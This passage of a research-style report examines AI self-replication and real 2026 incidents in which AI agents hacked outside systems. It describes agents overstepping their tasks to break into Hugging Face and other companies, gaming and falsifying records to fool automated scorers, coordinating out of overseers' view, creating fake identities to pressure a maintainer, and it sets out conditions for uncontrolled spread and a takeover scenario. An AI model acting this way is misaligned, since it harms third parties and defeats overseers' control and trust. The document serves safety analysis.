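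All the targets were much easier to hack than a well-run company's servers. Each website had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as a firewall or software that watches for intruders. Each also stored the login details for the whole machine where anyone who exploited the flaw could read them, which Air and colleagues concede is rare in practice. The agents knew the address of every target, and every machine they broke into had the right chips and enough disk space.

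Some of the lab's choices put the agents at a disadvantage. It used general-purpose harnesses, did not tune its instructions to any particular open-weight model, and did not train any of the models for the task. All the models tested predate the paper's publication in May 2026, so the rates are probably too low for the best models available by the end of the year, at least on targets like these.

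### When would the copies multiply?

A simple calculation, of the kind that epidemiologists use for infections, connects these success rates to the danger of uncontrolled spread. Suppose each copy gets to try k suitable machines before someone removes it, and each try produces a new working copy with probability p. On average, each copy then leaves behind

R = k × p

new ones. The population grows only if R is greater than 1. With p at 33 percent, the rate for Qwen3.6-27B, each copy needs more than three tries. At 6 percent, the rate for Qwen3.5-122B at the third step, it needs at least 17. If refusals also break the chain, that model's 6 successes in 421 runs push the requirement above 70.

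The 81 percent success rate for Opus 4.6 does not apply to this calculation because Opus installed a Qwen model. The next break-in would succeed at Qwen's rate, unless Opus kept directing the attack from its developer's servers, where the developer could cut it off.

Time would not be the main constraint. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. Ten days would allow at least 240 consecutive tries, if the copy had 240 suitable machines to try.

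Finding suitable machines is harder, and the experiment left out this step by supplying the addresses. As an invented example, if one reachable machine in 1,000 had the right chips, enough disk space and a flaw that the agent could exploit, a copy with a 33 percent success rate would have to probe about 3,000 machines for each new copy. At 6 percent, it would have to probe about 17,000. To get through 3,000 in ten days, it would have to probe one roughly every five minutes. Software can easily work at that pace, but defenders can look for scanning, along with very large file transfers and unexplained activity on the chips. Air and colleagues warn that transfers of this size are routine in organisations that work with AI, which are also the most likely to own suitable machines.

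An R above 1 does not guarantee growth either. If each copy makes four attempts to replicate, each with a 33 percent chance of success, it leaves 1.3 successors on average. A chain that starts from one copy would still die out about 43 percent of the time, because a few early failures are enough to end it. This favours human attackers over a runaway agent. If someone launched ten copies separately, all ten chains would almost never die out, and the attacker could start again if they did. An agent that has just escaped its developer's control might have a single copy and one chance.

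The calculation assumes every attempt is equally likely to succeed and ignores that suitable machines would run out as the copies took them over. Palisade has published its own interactive simulator, which The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes as showing a worst case. Users can change the number of targets, network speed, time allowed and success rate. The paper's list of settings does not include how quickly defenders remove copies, although removal largely determines k.

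### Worms that need fewer chips

The shortage of suitable machines matters less if most copies do not need to run a model. A month after Palisade's paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm built around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics chip. When the worm took over a machine with such a chip, it installed the model. On other machines it installed only the agent software, which sent its requests to a hijacked machine that had the model.

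Researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The worm found its own way through the network. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also read published warnings about three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended, and used them to exploit those flaws.

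The worm copied itself onto 88 percent of the machines it took over, so there was little gap between hacking and copying in this case. But many of these copies were not full self-replication, because they were on machines with no model of their own and would have stopped working if the machines they relied on had gone offline. The result is still worrying, because an attacker, human or otherwise, would need only a few machines with good chips to support a much larger number without them.

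Much of the agent's success came from human engineering. Small models tend to lose track of what they have tried and lack specialised knowledge, so Guan and colleagues built a harness that divides the attack into stages, stores the agent's findings and supplies technical information when needed. They argue that such models already reason well enough to be dangerous and mainly lack information. If so, a skilled criminal could build a similar harness, whereas a runaway agent would have to bring one this good with it or write its own.

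The network was also easier to attack than most real ones, because the researchers had put common weaknesses on every machine. They chose not to make the worm hide, and they withheld details that would help someone rebuild it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (August 2026) calls the result stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. It notes that defenders could still stop the spread by patching machines, isolating infected ones, cancelling stolen logins and dividing the network into separate zones. Guan and colleagues agree that isolation would help, but point out that fixing one flaw no longer stops a worm that can look for another.

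In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Zhou and Freeman argued that small models might be months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices. A model with 9 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. They also split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026).

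The boxes together produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. At that speed, a 100,000-token job would take an agent about three days. Zhou and Freeman accept that such a population would be slow and might take days to double, but they expect it to be hard to eliminate.

Zhou and Freeman tested copying on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole process, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models managed many individual steps but could not reliably complete them in sequence. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. Zhou and Freeman extrapolated from past progress to estimate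 that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

The critics had a strong case against calling this self-replication. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' software had launched the agents, that the agents' instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Anthropic's researchers had already disclosed that the open access made their result an upper bound. They had also said that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. So the agents did not hack anything, and the model directing them did not move. The experiment is still useful evidence that AI can install and run models on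 unfamiliar, very cheap hardware.

GLM-5.2 also has the opposite weakness to Opus 4. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it solved none of a set of challenges that required long, multi-step intrusions. It often completed the early stages but failed to finish. A well-defended network would probably have stopped it before it had anywhere to put a copy. But many household devices are so poorly secured that an agent might need very little hacking skill to spread between them.

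## Have AI agents hacked real systems without being told to?

AI agents have hacked real systems that nobody told them to attack. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computers of outside organisations while developers or their contractors were testing the models' hacking skill. In each case, the testers had told the agents to hack something, but intended them to attack practice targets.

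The largest case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. There are two detailed accounts of the attack. One is a technical report by OpenAI, whose models carried it out. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

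### From an impossible test to a real company

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each one received a program with a known flaw and had to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Each agent was instructed to use only that flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure. Every agent worked in its own sandbox, without direct internet access or any approved way to contact the others.

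OpenAI had lowered its safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products, and the agents ran without the usual system prompts or the second model that reviews risky actions. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a more restricted form.

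Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22 percent). These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, which suggests that the agents looked for other routes because they had failed.

The first signs of trouble came during training. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to get online through the server that supplied agents with software packages. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed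 the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

OpenAI had two better chances to stop the agents before the attack. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic crashed the server, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, closed the routes they knew about and let cyber tests resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

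Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave messages on the rebuilt server and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned each other work and set rules for sharing equipment. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began signing some messages cryptographically.

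On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return private data. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in, and about 700 took part in the attack overall. That afternoon they ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

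The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's private network and internal messaging. Along the way, they broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base.

Most of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, different agents in a separate test found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to gain administrator access to an OpenAI computer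 cluster. This set off an alarm on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI connected it to the Hugging Face break-in.

The episode came close to a loss of control. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time by ending their runs, but for eleven days after the agents got back online, it did not realise it needed to. Once it did, responders took hours to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and to block the test. They could not undo everything, because agents had already copied some of Hugging Face's private data into public repositories.

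### Answers or the scorer?

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. They had inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions related to the test.

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were looking for information at Hugging Face that would help them fool an automated scorer, which they expected to check how they had obtained their answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. They had inferred the check from the research paper that describes the test, but OpenAI had not actually set it up, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

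The investigators had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of them and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30. Most had several motives, with 97 showing interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or past attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to tell apart.

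Both accounts therefore describe reward hacking and differ mainly in emphasis. But the investigators' version better explains why agents that already had the flags went on to attack a company. It is also more worrying, because an agent trying to defeat the people or programs checking its work has a use for much wider access than an agent that can stop once it finds an answer. Some agents also ran small tests in which they falsified parts of the records of their own actions, to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

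The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few showed restraint. One declined to join because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to a dataset. The investigators' search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

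OpenAI traces this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the website had no option for this. The agent took full control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Nobody had told the agents to break into Hugging Face, but their training had rewarded them for getting around obstacles in similar ways.

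The independent investigation has important limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which ended on 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, which were very long, although Sol had taken part in the attack and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their main findings are still better supported than most claims about AI agents' motives, because the investigators had access to the agents' unedited reasoning and could trace messages to the agents that sent them.

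### The other break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. In each test, Claude had to find a flag on a fictional network. Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the environment.

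The three models behaved differently when they reached real computers. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, and in at least one it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used. Early in the run, Claude had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

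An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it realised that the target was real, it stopped.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as intended). It says that models that recognised a real system and kept going did so because they assumed the system was part of the exercise. This explanation fits much of what happened, but by Anthropic's own account, Opus 4.7 reasoned this way in only two of the four runs in which it continued.

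The UK's AI Security Institute discovered a similar problem in its own tests on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* confirms that agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

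The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, so none of them had escaped from a sandbox. It had also arranged for the developers' cyber filters to be off. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the institute's technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. Some had also received faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended scope. The institute says this does not fully explain what happened, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. It does not know when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

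Meta's case resembles Anthropic's. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) quotes Meta as blaming an error by Irregular, the same contractor, that gave a model unintended internet access during a cybersecurity test. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the victim's internal systems.

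Google learned in July that its Gemini model had hacked real companies, but did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal asked about it in September. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Google argued that disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that the company was real. Willison also describes a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May. If the report is correct, OpenAI's agents had already attacked an outside organisation before the Hugging Face attack.

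The Moonshot case involved an escape but no reported break-in at another organisation. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* reports that Kimi K3, the company's flagship model, escaped a sandbox developed by the UK institute. The research firm Frontier Security, not Moonshot, disclosed the escape. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributes it to a configuration flaw and records no direct harm.

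Two earlier cases are less clear examples of unprompted hacking. Anthropic disclosed in April that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had escaped, but the model had been told to break out and went beyond its instructions only when it posted about the exploit afterwards. An agent called ROME reportedly took computing resources without permission while a team linked to Alibaba was training it, but this would not necessarily mean it broke into another organisation's systems.

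### Hacking without copying

| Case | Task given | Unauthorised act | Apparent aim | Tried to copy weights or avoid shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Escape a sandbox | Posted details of its exploit publicly | To show it had succeeded | None reported |
| ROME | Training tasks | Took computing resources | Unclear | None reported |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Exploit a specified flaw in a practice program | Broke into Hugging Face and other systems | To fool the scorer or find answers | None reported; some agents sacrificed their own runs |
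| Claude Opus 4.7 | Find a flag on a fictional network | Broke into a real company and took data | To find the flag | No copying; no resistance reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Find a flag on a fictional network | Published malware and used stolen credentials | To find the flag | No copying; no resistance reported |
| Anthropic research model | Find a flag on a fictional network | Broke into a real company, then stopped | To find the flag | No copying; no resistance reported |
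| UK AISI tests | Solve a challenge on a simulated network | Tried to plant malicious code and deceive people | To solve the challenge | None reported |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Cybersecurity test | Broke into a company and changed its systems | Unclear | None reported |
| Gemini | Attack simulated companies | Broke into real companies, then stopped | To complete the exercise | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Cybersecurity test | Left its sandbox and reached the internet | Unclear | None reported |

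These cases support the part of the proxy view about hacking without human intent, but give almost no support to the part about self-replication. The models kept running on the servers where their developers or testers had put them, and the software that OpenAI's agents installed at Hugging Face was a small program for relaying commands, not a copy of a model. OpenAI reports no attempt to take model weights, even on 19 July, when agents had administrator access to one of its clusters.

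Some of OpenAI's agents acted against their own survival. Several groups tried to learn how the scorer worked, but an agent could find out only by submitting its answer, which ended its run. The groups therefore looked for agents with little time left that would volunteer to set up programs to send back information after their runs ended. In another experiment, an agent crashed its own target program after receiving permission on the condition that it accept "permadeath", since it could probably never complete its task afterwards.

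The agents did try to keep their projects going. The one that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then gave hundreds of assignments to others. A plan could therefore outlast the agent that made it, without anyone copying weights. For containment, this means that ending one run would not have stopped the work. However, OpenAI was supplying every new agent by continuing the test.

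The agents also showed signs of the resource-seeking that *The Basic AI Drives* predicts. Of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators sampled, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Mythos 5 tried to get money to buy a phone number, which it needed to get an email address so that it could publish its package. The agents sought these resources for a goal that would be complete when the test ended, so they had little reason to steal their own weights.

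### Warning shot or governance failure

Cotra gave the most alarming reading of the Hugging Face attack, writing in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier. Those hacks typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening a file of answers, while this attack involved more than a thousand agents working on projects that outlasted any one agent's run.

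Cotra expects that within six months agents will probably be capable of setting up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. Some readers mistook this for a prediction of a takeover in that time. From such a deployment, she argues, the agents could recruit newer models and weaken the systems that monitor them. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could come to control how it developed future models. By that time governments and armies might depend on those models too. She presents this as her personal view.

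Her figure is an impression rather than a measurement, since nobody knows how far away a takeover is or what halfway would look like. The weakest part of her argument is the change of goal it requires. The agents she studied were pursuing a passing score, and she concedes that they did not try very hard to be stealthy or plan for the long term. Later agents would have to pursue a goal that extended beyond the test. Her comparison with earlier reward hacks is easier to defend, because the increase in scale and cooperation is well documented.

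Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is also worried about the agents' cooperation. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) calls the attack a wake-up call because the agents worked as a swarm, changed their own goals together and made sacrifices for the group. He thinks AI systems are better at this than humans. The coordination looks less impressive in the transcripts. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead when none replied. Others confidently predicted computer resets that never happened. The agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

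Some commentators suspect that agents achieved more than the published evidence shows. The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that public evidence was "totally consistent" with agents having set up persistent rogue deployments inside OpenAI after 12 July. The independent investigation does not rule this out, because it stopped at 13 July and agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems later, but that does not show that it happened. OpenAI says it has since rebuilt the affected cluster, stopped running the research model and locked away its weights.

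In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the security company Recorded Future blames the attack on poor governance and argues that companies should worry about it for different reasons from those OpenAI gives. OpenAI's own timeline is good evidence for this view. Its staff knew in June that agents were misusing a server, let the test continue, and restarted it two days after finding that agents had taken the server over. Anthropic and the UK institute concede that they too should have watched their tests more closely. In several cases, people had also left agents a way out, either by mistake, as at Irregular, or on purpose, as at the institute.

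The reply that such errors explain the escape but not the attack is weakest for Claude Mythos 5 and Anthropic's research model. Anthropic had told both models to attack a network and assured them that everything was simulated, so the error explains a good part of the attack too. A human security tester with the same false information might have hacked the same companies.

The reply is much stronger for Hugging Face. The agents there exploited flaws that OpenAI did not know about, had instructions that ruled out other methods, and often recognised that the company was off limits. The reply also applies to the UK tests, where some agents targeted real people although they could have solved the challenge as intended. Models that found an open route to the internet also behaved differently from one another. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while Gemini and Anthropic's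 research model stopped. These were not controlled comparisons, as Anthropic cautions about its own cases, but they suggest that the open route is not the whole explanation and that a model's training affects what it does with that access.

Both explanations can be true, and they lead to different remedies. Better isolation and faster responses would have prevented most of these incidents. But according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt security controls alone will be enough as agents become more capable. OpenAI plans to change how it trains models as well as how it confines them. It later found that agents were far less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products.

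The order of events makes it unlikely that the developers staged the incidents to show off how powerful their models were, a more cynical theory that Pinsent Masons also notes. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI did, Google kept its cases quiet for about two months, and the victims in Anthropic's cases had not noticed anything until the company contacted them. Developers still have an interest in how the public interprets such incidents, which is a good reason to give more weight to the transcripts than to the companies' descriptions.

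In its technical report, OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and predicts that criminals and other hostile actors will refine such groups of agents and use them on purpose. The agents found new flaws, divided up the work and moved through Hugging Face's network faster than the company could respond. This illustrates the shared-capability claim, because someone who wanted to rob Hugging Face would have needed the agents to do much the same.

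## Does skill at hacking show how dangerous an autonomous agent is?

A hacking test measures only whether an autonomous agent can do harm. The danger also depends on how often the agent tries to and whether anyone stops it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed considerable skill, but that skill does not explain why they went after a company that was off limits, or why OpenAI took days to stop them.

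Suppose an operator gives an agent N tasks. A rough formula for the expected number of harmful break-ins, H, is

H = N × t × s × u

where t is the chance that the agent tries to break in somewhere during a task, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and u is the chance that nobody stops a successful attempt in time. Huang and colleagues' loss-of-control score is a product for the same reason: if any factor is close to zero, so is the total.

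Hacking tests estimate s. They indicate danger only if t and u are roughly the same for every model or rise with s.

### How fast hacking skill is growing

UK AISI measures hacking skill by the length of the tasks a model can complete alone, where length is the time a human expert would need. It explained the method in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026. The tasks are self-contained exercises, such as working out how a compiled program operates or breaking into a practice website. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. From a model's results on all the tasks, it calculates a "time horizon", the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

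UK AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date. In late 2025, it reported that models could complete half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024, and estimated that the horizon was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the earlier rate, the horizon grows almost threefold in a year; at the later rate, it grows almost sixfold.

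Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models with help from ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. UK AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on general software tasks. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Lyptus used METR's method and any flaw in it would affect both estimates.

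Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, which would take about 23 months at the February rate, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview six or seven months apart. Part of the jump may be because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out. AISI does not know whether the two newer models are a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

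Near-perfect scores also mean these tasks can no longer measure the best models. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the results give little idea of how long a task Mythos Preview could complete. The institute also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a horizon. In its larger exercises it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and it thought performance would have kept improving with more.

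Those larger exercises are simulated company networks. Mythos Preview finished one of them, a 32-step attack called The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. The agents started with access to both networks, and nobody was defending them, so the results show that models can sustain a long attack but not how they would fare against active defenders.

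Hacking skill has continued to rise since then. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack. On challenges where the testers had planted no flaw, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy ones, against 14 percent for Sol, and 39 percent of the hard ones, against 17 percent. Neither model solved any at the highest level, "Elite". On a separate set of multi-stage attacks, the average success rate was 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 27 percent for Sol.

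Some of what these tests record as skill may be cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, examined 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks. Some models looked up published solutions or read the answer from the computers running the test. When models were not warned against cheating, they passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent if passes that involved cheating are excluded. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. A score that has not been checked for cheating therefore reflects both how well a model hacks and how willing it is to break the rules. UK AISI tries to avoid this problem by reading the transcripts behind its published results.

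### How often agents break the rules

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) studied rule-breaking directly. It counted a run as cheating if the model took a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal by a shortcut. In a hacking test, the rules allow a model to attack some machines and not others, so cheating can itself be unauthorised hacking. In one run, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert.

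An AI monitor checked the record of each run for cheating, including the model's reasoning where available. Every model cheated in some runs, and more capable models did not cheat more often. UK AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not just on its capability.

This is weak evidence against the measurement claim. The study tested five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With so few, even a correlation of 0.8 would turn up by chance about one time in ten, so the study could easily have missed a real link. The models were also all close to the frontier, which leaves little variation in skill to compare.

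The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers 20 models from more developers and reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) says cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

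| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, but they cheat much less than most. Opus 5.5 also cheats less than Opus 5. If hacking skill increases with general capability, using it to predict cheating on these tasks would often rank the models in reverse order. This may be because the leading companies have trained their newest models not to cheat. It may also be because stronger models are better at recognising tests and cheat less when they recognise one, which would make their low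 cheating rates less reassuring.

Suppose two agents have the same hacking skill and each succeeds in half its attempts. The first tries to break in as often as GPT-6.2 Astra cheats, and the second as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash does. Defenders stop nine in ten successful attempts before they cause harm. Over 10,000 tasks, the first agent would make 80 attempts and cause 4 harmful break-ins, while the second would make 6,280 attempts and cause 314. Both would get the same score on a hacking test, although the second would cause about 78 times as many harmful break-ins.

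Even if all the first agent's attempts succeeded, it would cause only 8 harmful break-ins, so a higher success rate could not make up the difference. But greater skill could make each break-in worse by letting the agent into a bank when it could previously break into only a badly run website.

The ratio of 78 is very uncertain. Faisal reports that the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. For a model that almost never cheats, a few runs either way make a large difference. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate were 2 percent, the ratio would be 31. The measurements also depend on recognising cheating, and Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human reviewers and AI judges can both be unreliable at this. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in the tasks, so that software can detect when a model takes one.

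### From cheating to hacking unasked

Cheating on tasks is only a rough proxy for hacking without being asked. An agent that deletes a colleague's file to save space might never attack a stranger's server. Faisal gives some reason to expect a connection, citing research Anthropic published in August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But nobody has shown that a 78-fold increase in cheating comes with a proportional increase in break-ins at companies.

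The UK tests that went wrong in July provide a more direct comparison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 percent of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3 percent. Both models are highly skilled at hacking, yet Mythos 5 overstepped about seven times as often. Sol's figure comes from a single run, and some agents had faulty instructions, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The comparison is still better evidence than the cheating rates, because the behaviour is much closer to what people fear.

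How often an agent oversteps also depends on its circumstances. OpenAI found that its production instructions and software cut attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold. That appears to be a bigger difference than the one between the best and worst of Gray Swan's 20 models, although the two companies measured different things.

Instructions alone are less dependable. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat, listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often after at least one of the warnings. Models also shifted from searching the web to probing the computers that ran the test, so a larger share of the remaining cheating resembled hacking.

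Pressure can make an agent more likely to attempt replication, the opposite effect to a good set-up. This probably explains why most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested tried to replicate, while UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts. A low rate of attempts in a test without pressure is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave under pressure.

Real-world records are no easier to turn into a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four break-ins of real systems and nothing else as serious. That is about one in 120 million, but most of the transcripts provide little evidence of how inclined agents are to attack. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out only 9.2 million for closer review, and an agent without internet access cannot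 attack a company even if it is inclined to.

### Whether anyone notices

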